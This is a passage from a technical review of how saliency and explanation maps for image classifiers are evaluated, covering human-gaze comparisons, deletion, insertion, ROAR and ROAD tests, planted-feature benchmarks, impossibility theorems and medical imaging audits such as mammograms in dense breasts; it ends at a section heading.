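The result shows that a few pixels can be sufficient, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the rest. In the photograph with two red tags, either tag was sufficient for the classifier's full score, and the same could be true of many small sets of pixels in one picture. The sufficient pixels may also have contrasted sharply with their neighbours, even if they meant nothing to a person. Overinterpretation is therefore stronger evidence against assuming that networks need what people recognise than against assuming that they use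 what stands out.

### Comparing people with networks

A more direct approach compares where people look with what a network's explanation map highlights. Van Dyck and colleagues showed 45 people 420 photographs from 12 categories. They divided each picture into 16 blocks and noted which block people looked at on average in the first 150 milliseconds after their gaze reached the picture. They then checked whether the peak of a Grad-CAM map fell in the same block.

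The saliency map's peak and people's average fixation fell in the same block for 11.67% of the pictures with ResNet-18 and 17.14% with vNet. In vNet, the area each filter covers grows from layer to layer roughly as it does in the human visual system. Picking one of the 16 blocks at random would give 6.25%. But people's average fixations fell almost entirely in the four central blocks. If they were spread evenly over those four, a map that always peaked in the same central block would agree 25% of the time, more often than either network's maps did. vNet's maps also peaked mostly in the centre, while ResNet-18's peaked more often near the margins, so a shared centre bias could explain much of vNet's advantage.

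Models whose maps were closer to human gaze didn't perform better either. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet classified 95.5% of the pictures correctly, compared with 90.0% for people, but its maps agreed least with their gaze.

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern across 84 networks. Their human maps came mainly from *ClickMe*, a game in which one person reveals the parts of a picture that seem most useful for recognising the object while a partner tries to name it. They correlated these maps with the networks' gradient maps and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two groups of people.

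DenseNet-121 matched people best, reaching 38% of the agreement between people. Among more accurate networks, agreement with people tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt that classified 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, reached 22%. People concentrated on parts such as animals' faces, while the networks' maps included more of the surroundings. The average of all the human maps, which is brightest in the middle and is the same for every picture, matched people at least as well as half of the networks did.

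These comparisons are partly circular. They are supposed to show whether networks rely on the same regions as people, but an explanation map stands in for the network's reliance, and whether such maps show reliance is the very thing in doubt. Low agreement could mean that accurate networks use different regions, or that their gradients are noisier. A simple function shows how misleading slopes can be:

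f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(1000x).

The outputs of f and g never differ by more than 0.001, but the slope of f is always 1, while the slope of g varies between 0 and 2. Two networks could likewise give almost the same answers but have very different gradient maps.

The circularity is worse when researchers train on the maps. Fel and colleagues designed a *neural harmonizer*, which penalizes differences between a network's gradient map and the human map during training. The four kinds of network they trained this way agreed more with people and were more accurate than the same networks with ordinary training. The greater agreement is unsurprising, since the training rewarded it. Accuracy doesn't depend on an explanation map, so its improvement is more informative, but it could come from the additional human data without the network relying on the marked regions as people do.

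Performance on altered pictures is a better measure. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues had 199 people decide quickly whether a picture showed an animal when only some of its important pixels were visible. They report that more accurate networks were also less like people on this test. Noisy gradients are therefore less likely to explain the whole trend.

Schwinn, Precup and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Machine's Gaze*, also avoided explanation maps. Their program blurs a picture except for a small area, then moves the sharp area to wherever it most helps a network classify the picture. The program didn't learn from eye-tracking data, yet its paths resembled human eye movements more closely than those of existing models built without such data, many of which look toward whatever stands out. So the places most useful for classifying a picture can predict gaze better than the places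 that stand out. But a network that receives the whole picture in focus doesn't need to choose where to look, so it may rely on other regions.

### When conspicuity is a good guess

Most of these experiments measured what networks use without computing a conspicuity map, so we can only partly infer what they imply about conspicuity. They suggest that the guess that classifiers rely on the parts that stand out works best when the striking region also predicts the label in the training data and the rest of the picture contains little information. Photographs of products on white backgrounds usually meet both conditions. The guess works worst when the useful information is spread over large areas. For example, a class such as farmland can fill an aerial photograph, and Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing the texture in aerial photographs substantially reduced accuracy.

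In the nature reserve, the guess would do well or badly depending on what the training photographs had in common:

| Part of the photograph | Conspicuity | Likely reliance of a network trained to recognise ibex |
|---|---|---|
| Red tag, if tags usually appear beside ibex | High | High, since the tag is easy to extract and predicts the label |
| Red tag, if tags are equally common without ibex | High | Low, since using the tag would not improve the answers |
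| Scree slope, if mostly ibex appear on scree | Low | Possibly high, since the slope covers many pixels |
| Texture of the ibex's coat | Low | Possibly high, especially in older convolutional networks |

A conspicuity map can therefore suggest shortcuts to test, especially small, vivid objects that often appear with one class, but it would miss the scree.

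## How can we test whether a model uses a highlighted region?

To test whether a model relies on a region, researchers have to alter the region and run the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut the watermark out of the horse photographs. Judging a whole map takes many such changes, so researchers automate them.

### Deleting and restoring regions

The *deletion* test removes regions from an image in order of saliency, highest first, and records the class score or probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the score falls early. The *insertion* test starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so the score should rise early. The area under the score curve summarizes each test in one number, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

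In a made-up example, a photograph has four regions, and a classifier adds 3 points to its "ibex" score for the horns, 2 for the body, 1 for a red tag and none for the slope. A faithful explanation map ranks the regions in that order. The conspicuity map ranks the tag first, then the horns, the body and the slope. The last column gives the average over all possible orders.

| Regions removed | Explanation map | Conspicuity map | Random order |
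|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The average score stands in for the area under the curve. Insertion gives averages of 4.0, 3.4 and 3.0, so it ranks the three orders the same way.

The conspicuity map beats the random order because the horns and body stand out from the slope and also support the class. Its good score means that, for this photograph, it ordered the regions by their effect on this model better than chance would, but it doesn't mean that the map contains information about the model. For a classifier that gives all 6 points for the slope, the same map would average 4.8, much worse than the random order's 3.0. An explanation method therefore has to beat model-free baselines as well as a random order. Otherwise its score may come from images in which the high-contrast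 regions happen to be the ones that support the class.

Deletion and insertion must agree in this example because the classifier simply adds up its evidence, which real networks don't do. In the photograph with two red tags, either tag is enough for the full score of 6. Deleting the first tag therefore doesn't change the score, but adding it to a blank image restores the full score. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that deletion makes whichever of two such features is removed first look useless.

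### Images the network has never seen

A photograph with grey holes looks like nothing in the training data. If the score falls, the network may have lost its evidence, or the holes may have confused it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the effect of this confusion can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still in the pictures, but the first network could not use it.

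Their solution is *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

The better the map, the further accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. As model-free baselines, they used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges. These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet:

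| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Sobel edge filter | 72.9% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 72.9% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.3% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4% | 41.6% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 69.2% | 39.2% | 10.4% |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation mostly did worse than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues write that all three did worse at every threshold, but Guided Backpropagation was slightly ahead of random when they removed only 10% of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else. Both compute the map for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the map values, and VarGrad takes the variance of the values themselves. The versions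 in the table start from the gradient.

Part of the poor result comes from how the researchers ranked the pixels. They kept the signs of the values, so a pixel that counted strongly against the class ranked last and stayed in the image. When they squared the values first, which ranks pixels the same way as dropping the signs, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues also drop the signs, so the main result doesn't apply to them.

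### What retraining measures

Retraining replaces the network that the map explains with a different one. Suppose an explanation map correctly marks the tag as what the tag classifier relies on. ROAR removes the tag from every photograph and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the animal instead and is just as accurate. The correct map would then fail the test. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection. Hooker and colleagues concede that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone, which is partly why they remove increasing shares of the pixels.

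Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 input features, all affected by a shared source of noise. Only four contain information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the informative features had gone first. With retraining, it stayed level until only the four informative features were left.

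The ROAR paper treats the early fall in accuracy as an error of the test without retraining. But a linear model like the one in the paper can use the 12 uninformative inputs to cancel the shared noise, which makes them suppressors. If the original model did this, it relied on those inputs, and the early fall correctly reflected that. After retraining, the new model can cancel the noise with the four remaining inputs alone. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information is left in the images, which is closer to task-informativeness than to reliance. Deletion without retraining tests the original model, but on unfamiliar images.

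ROAR also favours blurry maps. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so a network can often guess a missing pixel from those around it. A grainy map removes scattered pixels and leaves most of their neighbours, while a smooth map removes whole patches. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports ROAR results on CIFAR-10 that fit this explanation. With Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone, while Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues had not tested, did well. The 2021 team suspected that smoothness helped Grad-CAM. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, its results rose to about the same level.

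Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that this is a general problem. Blurring a finished map with a fixed filter uses neither the model nor the data, so it can't add information about the model. Yet such processing often improved the ROAR score, and blurrier maps tended to score better on all three datasets. A conspicuity map is smooth because the program computes it on a coarse grid, so it would probably benefit too. The Sobel filter marks thin lines, so its poor ROAR result doesn't show how a conspicuity map would do.

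### Holes that give away the class

The shape or position of the removed area can reveal the answer. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so ROAR removes pixels on that side, and the retrained network only has to detect which side is missing pixels. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the map a poor score even though the map marked the right region.

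Rong, Leemann and colleagues found that this happens with real images in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which show where the removed pixels were but contain no pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the model reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. A random mask reveals nothing about the class, which may be one reason the random ranking did so well in ROAR.

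They describe the problem with an equation:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

where x′ is the altered image, C is the class, M is the mask and I is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third would offset it, but it is close to zero if the holes are plainly visible, because x′ then already reveals M.

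The remedy is to make the missing pixels hard to detect. Rong and colleagues fill each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have the value 12 and the diagonal ones 6, the filled pixel gets 4 × 12/6 + 4 × 6/12 = 10. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their regularity.

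Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. A method that does well in one order should also do well in the other. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when removed pixels were filled with the average colour, and it rose to 0.61 with the new fill. The new fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary, since rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal. The version without retraining, called *ROAD* for "remove and debias", took 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

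Greater consistency doesn't prove that the ranking is right, because both orders of removal could share a bias. Song and colleagues found that blurrier maps also have an advantage in ROAD. The fill can also put back what the test was meant to remove. If a map marks only the inside of a red tag, the program fills the hole with red from the tag's border, and the image still shows a red tag.

### How the fill and the class change the result

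Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much such choices matter for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Two of them set the patch to an extreme dark or bright value outside the range of the scans, and one used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, *attention masking*, left the patch out of the transformer's computation altogether. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

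| Ranking | Extreme dark | Extreme bright | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout adds class-specific gradients to attention rollout. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own slope instead of the average slope, which avoids the error in the earlier example, where Grad-CAM marked a location the network didn't use.

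With the extreme dark fill, all the methods scored about the same as random removal, probably because the fill disturbed the network so much that the order of removal hardly mattered. With attention masking, the same maps clearly beat random removal. An engineer could therefore conclude from one fill that Grad-CAM is worthless and from another that it works well. Poolpol and colleagues also report that the ranking of the two best methods depends on the fill, but this evidence is weaker because the two methods' confidence intervals overlap in every column.

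Deletion also puts methods that give one map for all classes, such as plain attention rollout, at a disadvantage, because it measures confidence in a single class. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific methods' maps over the three classes and used absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random order. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from explaining a specific class, although the change to absolute gradients may also have contributed.

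They list the size of the removed regions, which also affects occlusion maps, as another sensitive choice but did not vary it.

### Adding noise to the foreground or the background

Noise can disturb a region without blanking it out. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used noise to test Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. They had trained the model with a reward that depended partly on its saliency map and increased with the share of the map inside a box that people had drawn around the relevant region. The training raised this share from 19% to 30%. As with the neural harmonizer, this increase is weak evidence of greater reliance because the training rewarded it.

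The noise test avoids this circularity because it doesn't use a map. Gong and colleagues added noise of two strengths to either the foreground or the background of the test images and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The column headings in their published table appear to be in the wrong order, since stronger noise would otherwise have raised accuracy. If the columns alternate between foreground and background, accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

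| Noise | Original model | Model after Saliency-R1 training |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, foreground | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Weaker, background | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Stronger, foreground | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Stronger, background | 15.4 | 15.4 |

On this reading, the trained model relies more on the foreground than the original does. Gong and colleagues add that background noise harms it less, but these figures don't support that. Training doesn't seem to have reduced the model's reliance on the background.

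They also ran deletion and insertion tests on their method for computing the maps, and the two tests ranked the methods differently. Scores run from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the original. When they removed the top 15% of the pixels from a set of captioned photographs, their method had the best (lowest) score of the seven tested, at 59.5, while a rival method called TAM came fifth with 79.3. When they restored the top 15% to a blank image, TAM had the best (highest) score, at 23.5, and their method came second with 14.4. A method can find pixels whose removal lowers the score without finding the pixels that are most useful on their own.

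### Planting the evidence

None of these tests has a known right answer to compare the map with. Researchers can supply one by controlling what the network learns. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* introduces BAM, the benchmark with the object network and the scene network. BAM includes three tests and 100,000 images that combine ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene.

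The first test takes the average importance of the object's pixels in the object network's map and subtracts their average importance in the scene network's map. A good method gives a large difference. A conspicuity map, which only marks what stands out in the image, would always give exactly zero because it would be the same for both networks. Grad-CAM did best among the heat maps.

In a finer version of the test, the researchers trained ten scene networks, varying how many of the ten scene classes contained a dog. When only the bamboo forests contained one, removing it reduced accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When every class contained one, removing it reduced accuracy only from 95% to 93%. As the dog's effect on accuracy fell, so did its importance in the Grad-CAM maps. The Guided Backpropagation maps showed the dog's edges in every case.

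In the second test, a pasted object should receive less importance than the scenery it covers, because the scene network did slightly better without the objects. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this condition most often.

For the third test, the researchers adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until it had almost no effect on any of the class scores. In one example, the scores changed by a total distance of 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9. The dog was still plainly visible. Most methods still gave the area much more importance with the dog than without it in over 80% of the images. Grad-CAM and the gradient were again the exceptions.

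This comes close to a direct test of whether maps highlight what stands out or what changes the output. But a patch can have no overall effect because its parts cancel each other out. If the dog's head adds 3 points and its body subtracts 3, the network relies on both, and a map that marks the head is correct. The researchers used only the positive values in each map, so such a case would look like an error.

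Zhou and colleagues point out that planting a feature doesn't force a network to use it. Even if every photograph from one class contains a watermark, the network may still recognise the class by the animal. BAM's researchers checked for this by removing the dog. Zhou and colleagues instead make the original evidence less reliable by changing the labels. They keep each label with probability r and otherwise switch it to the other of two classes. Apart from luck, a network that ignores the planted feature can then reach an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 80% when r is 0.8. When r is 0.5, the labels are random and the limit falls to 50%, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the planted feature.

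They applied this to photographs of similar bird species and planted one of five artefacts in the images of one class: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Of 100 networks trained with r = 0.5, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, Zhou and colleagues computed the share of a map's total importance that fell in the altered region,

share = (sum of |Eᵢ| inside the region) / (sum of |Eᵢ| over the whole image),

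and expected it to be close to 100%. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by averaging over many combinations of visible and hidden regions. On average, it put 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image. The methods also found the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence, although the absence was just as informative.

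Making the artefact more visible did not consistently raise its share, except in SHAP maps of watermarked images. This is evidence against the idea that maps always highlight whatever stands out. But the methods also did not reliably find the less visible artefacts, which people are most likely to miss.

The target of 100% may be too strict. High accuracy proves that the information about the label comes from the altered region, but the network may also need the rest of the picture. For example, it may judge whether a patch is unusually bright by comparing it with its surroundings, which are then suppressors. A map that correctly marks those surroundings would lose points. However, this can't easily explain why the methods performed so differently on different artefacts. Before anyone relies on a map, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a network that must use a known feature and checking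 whether the chosen method finds it.

### What the values alone cannot prove

Even a method that passes such a test can mislead on another network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves limits for methods that are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients is complete because its values add up to the change in score from the baseline, and linear because its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps.

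A single input x with a baseline of 0 is enough to see the difficulty. Compare two models:

- Model f is f(x) = x.
- Model g is g(x) = 3x up to x = 1 and g(x) = 4 − x above it.

Both models score 2 at x = 2 and 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires an attribution value of 2 for x in both cases. But if x rises to 2.1, f rises to 2.1 and g falls to 1.9. The user therefore can't tell from a positive value whether increasing the input would raise or lower the score.

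An attribution value of zero also doesn't show that the model ignores an input. Suppose the score is h(x) = x up to x = 1 and 2 − x above it. At x = 2 the score is 0, the same as at the baseline x = 0, so x gets an attribution value of 0. But lowering x to 1 would raise the score to 1.

More generally, the theorems show that infinitely many pairs of models have the same map but respond in completely different ways to small changes to the image, and infinitely many pairs respond identically to such changes but have different maps. This happens because a complete method has to account for the whole difference in output between the baseline and the image, while users often ask about small changes to the image.

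The proofs concern what is possible when nothing more is known about the model. They don't show how often trained image classifiers behave like g or h, and a method may do well on a particular network. They also don't rule out finding the answer by experiment. To find out what happens when the red tag fades, an engineer can fade the tag in the photograph and run the classifier again.

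## What do medical images show about contrast, localization and reliance?

Studies of medical classifiers often measure localization because radiologists' outlines of tumours and other lesions make it easy to check where an explanation map points. For example, *ReViT-RF*, a study of lung tumours in CT scans, assesses the reliability of Grad-CAM maps by how well they overlap with the outlined tumours. But many tumours stand out from the tissue around them, so a map could highlight them just by following contrast. A doctor who sees a highlighted tumour may still take the map as proof that the classifier used the cancer.

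The first large comparisons found that saliency maps overlapped poorly with the areas of disease in medical images. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, compared seven methods with radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), by Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, cites a 2021 study by Arun and others that also found limited agreement with outlined disease.

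### What a map scores by luck

A localization score is hard to interpret without its *chance level*, the score of a map that contains no information. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, uses two scores with explicit chance levels. The first is the *pointing game*, in which a map scores a hit if its highest point lies within 5 mm of the lesion. A random point in the breast hits with the probability

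(area of the lesion and its 5 mm margin) / (area of the breast).

A round lesion with a radius of 10 mm covers 3.1 cm², or 7.1 cm² with the margin. The median non-dense breast in Jaheen's data covers 198 cm² of the image, so the chance level for this lesion is 7.1/198 ≈ 3.6%. The median dense breast covers 159 cm², which gives 4.4%.

The second score, the *energy lift*, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the average importance of a lesion pixel and that of a pixel elsewhere in the breast. Each additional bit doubles the ratio. If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and gets 7.5% of the map's total importance, its pixels are on average about four times as important as the others, which gives a lift of about 2 bits. A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size.

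Both chance levels treat all positions alike, but many diseases usually occur in particular places. A map of typical lesion locations can outscore trained classifiers, according to a 2026 workshop paper on coronary artery calcium that Jaheen cites, *The metric, not the model* by Bathineni and others. Such a map is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the patient's image or the classifier.

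Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much of a localization score comes from position. The main test used 984 boxes that radiologists drew around eight kinds of finding. Qiu turned each explanation map into a box, then shifted the box, placed it at random or centred it in the image, keeping its size the same. A box counted as a hit if at least a tenth of its area lay inside the radiologist's box.

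Averaged over the eight findings, Grad-CAM's boxes hit 54.7% of the time, and the best of the moved boxes hit 40.6%. For class activation mapping, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, the figures were 49.0% and 39.2%. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed place hit every time with class activation mapping. Among the other seven findings, Grad-CAM reliably beat the moved boxes on three, and class activation mapping did so on two. Qiu's test is strict, so these counts are lower limits.

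On a second set of X-rays, Grad-CAM averaged 59.8%, slightly below the 60.6% for its moved boxes. The test can be passed, since radiologists' outlines beat the moved boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison.

### Cancers in dense breasts

Dense breasts contain more fibrous and glandular tissue and less fat. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so a cancer there can be hard to see. Jaheen's audit tests whether explanation maps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts and, if so, whether the image or the classifier is the cause.

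Jaheen trained three kinds of network (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) to tell malignant lesions from benign ones on digitized film mammograms. The audit covers 1,345 views with a cancer, each showing one breast from above or from the side. Of these, 632 are of dense breasts and 713 of non-dense ones. Jaheen computed Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion maps for every view, using networks that had not trained on that patient's images.

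Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% of those in non-dense breasts. A random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so a lower chance of hitting a lesion at random doesn't explain the difference. The other two methods also did worse in dense breasts on both scores.

Part of the reason is that the two groups had different cancers. In dense breasts, 58.7% of the lesions were calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, compared with 31.8% in non-dense breasts. Most of the others were masses, or solid lumps, which scored 1.81 bits higher than calcifications. The difference of 27 percentage points would produce a gap of about 0.27 × 1.81 ≈ 0.5 bits even if density had no effect on the maps.

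Jaheen used a regression to compare similar cases, adjusting for lesion type, the sizes of the lesion and the breast, and several other factors that together make up the *case mix*. The table shows the dense group's score minus the non-dense group's:

| Method | Energy lift, unadjusted | Energy lift, adjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
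| Grad-CAM | −0.86 bits | −0.15 bits | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 bits | +0.10 bits | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 bits | −0.56 bits | −12.7 | −6.8 |

With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Jaheen therefore applied Holm's correction, which raises the p-values so that the chance of any false positive within a group of tests stays at or below 5%. Of the adjusted gaps in the table, only occlusion's −0.56 bits remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.040. This gap means that the ratio of lesion to background importance was 32% lower in dense breasts.

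Even this result is fragile. Jaheen assumed in the regression that case mix affects all three methods equally, but a statistical test contradicted this. When Jaheen let the effect differ between methods, all three gaps were about −0.2 bits and none was significant. Occlusion's gap also came mostly from EfficientNet-B3, where it was −1.19 bits, compared with −0.07 for ResNet-50.

The adjustment may also remove too much. If dense tissue hides masses but not calcifications (calcium specks), doctors will find fewer masses in dense breasts, and density will have caused the high share of calcifications. In an exploratory analysis, Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density could not have caused, such as breast size, and the gap for Grad-CAM was still −0.51 bits. The unadjusted gap, whatever its cause, describes the maps that patients with dense breasts would get.

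### Is it the image or the classifier?

Jaheen first compared the explanation maps with a conspicuity map, a difference of Gaussians that marks bright spots a few millimetres wide. The conspicuity map's energy lift was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, which confirms that the lesions there stand out less. All three explanation methods had larger unadjusted gaps, but only occlusion's excess over the conspicuity map, 0.83 bits, remained after correction.

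A larger gap doesn't by itself rule out contrast as the cause, because the gap in bits depends on how sharply a map separates high values from low ones. Suppose a conspicuity map gives lesions twice the background value in non-dense breasts and 1.5 times in dense ones. The scores are 1 bit and 0.58 bits, a gap of 0.42 bits. Squaring every value in the map doubles both scores and widens the gap to 0.83 bits, even though no classifier is involved.

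In the second, more informative control, Jaheen replaced all the networks' learned weights with random ones, as in a randomization test, and the density gap disappeared. The trained networks' gap was larger by 0.84 bits for Grad-CAM and by 0.67 bits for Integrated Gradients, which Jaheen tested only on ResNet-50. Both differences remained significant after correction. The gap therefore depends on what the networks learned, not only on the image and the explanation method. But the networks may have learned to respond to contrast. When Jaheen also adjusted for how visible each lesion was, using a radiologist's rating and the conspicuity map's score, occlusion's gap shrank to −0.18 bits and the gaps for the other two methods rose above zero.

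Jaheen tested faithfulness with ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the pixels ranked most important first lowered the score more than removing those ranked least important first. The adjusted differences between dense and non-dense breasts in this test were not significant after correction. The maps thus ranked pixels better than chance for nearly every view, but this test is easy to pass. The conspicuity map might have passed it too, but Jaheen gives no ROAD result for that map. The test also removed up to 20% of the breast, while the median lesion covers 1.3%, so a map could pass even if the lesion had no effect on the score.

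The last control measured reliance on the lesion without using a map. Jaheen filled in the lesion and its margin from the surrounding tissue, recorded the drop in the class score, and subtracted the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. For example, if filling in the lesion lowers the score by 1.0 and filling in the other regions lowers it by 0.2 on average, the difference is 0.8. The measured difference was 0.34 lower in dense breasts, and 0.24 lower after adjustment. The adjusted figure comes from an exploratory analysis, and its uncorrected 95% interval, −0.46 to −0.02, barely excludes zero.

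If the networks relied less on the lesions in dense breasts, a faithful map should give those lesions less importance. Some of the poor localization may therefore accurately show what the networks relied on. The networks were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an AUC of 0.755 compared with 0.820, so the maps may have reflected a weakness in the networks themselves.

However, the fill may exaggerate the difference in reliance. A white lesion in white tissue looks much like its surroundings, so filling it in changes the image less than it would in a fatty breast. Occlusion has the same problem because it blurs each region, which may partly explain why it had the largest gap.

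The data also leave out the hardest cases, cancers that dense tissue hid completely, because every view contains a lesion that a radiologist had found.

### Better aim without better faithfulness

Akter and colleagues tested whether improving localization also improves faithfulness. They trained a ResNet-50 on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients to distinguish three types of brain tumour. They then trained a second version with the added requirement that flipping or cropping a slice should flip or crop its Grad-CAM map in the same way. They did not use the tumour outlines to train either version.

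| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | Higher |
| Map peaks on the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Share of importance on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Removal of whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Localization improved for all three types of tumour, but the faithfulness results were mixed. The new training scored better on insertion, the old training scored better on deletion, and the two tied on the third test. These scores are averages over five splits of the patients with a single random seed, and Akter and colleagues do not treat small differences between them as significant. The experiment therefore shows a clear gain in localization without a clear gain in faithfulness, but it doesn't show that faithfulness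 stayed the same.

The ordinary network classified 94.9% of pituitary tumours correctly, but only 7.1% of its map peaks fell on the tumour. It may have used something else in the image. Akter and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of brain slice. If the network relied on those clues, a faithful map would not peak on the tumour.

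The deletion test seems to support this explanation, but the ordinary network may simply tend to answer "meningioma", another tumour type, when a picture is badly damaged. For pituitary tumours, its deletion score was 0.07, by far the best of the three types, so its confidence collapsed when the highlighted regions were removed. But its insertion score for these tumours was the worst, at 0.43. For meningiomas, both scores were high, at 0.69 for deletion and 0.96 for insertion. A tendency to answer "meningioma" would lower both scores for pituitary tumours and raise both for meningiomas, whatever the maps marked. Akter and colleagues don't include a comparison with a random order of removal, which would help to settle this.

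Qiu's study gives a more direct example of a map that localizes well without being faithful to the classifier. Qiu used a separate network, trained without disease labels, to score each patch of a chest X-ray by how unusual it looked next to the same patch in 1,000 other people's X-rays. The map doesn't depend on the classifier. It resembles a conspicuity map, except that it compares a region with other images instead of with its surroundings. With a stricter measure of overlap, it still hit 50.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for class activation mapping and 53.3% for Grad-CAM.

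Multiplying this map by the classifier's class activation map raised the figure to 59.8%. Part of the gain came from drawing smaller boxes, and Qiu developed the method on the same boxes used to score it. Qiu also covered patches of the X-rays and compared the resulting changes in the classifier's score with the maps. The combined map was the least faithful of the three, which is unsurprising because half of its information comes from a source the classifier never used.

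### Similar overlap, different reliance

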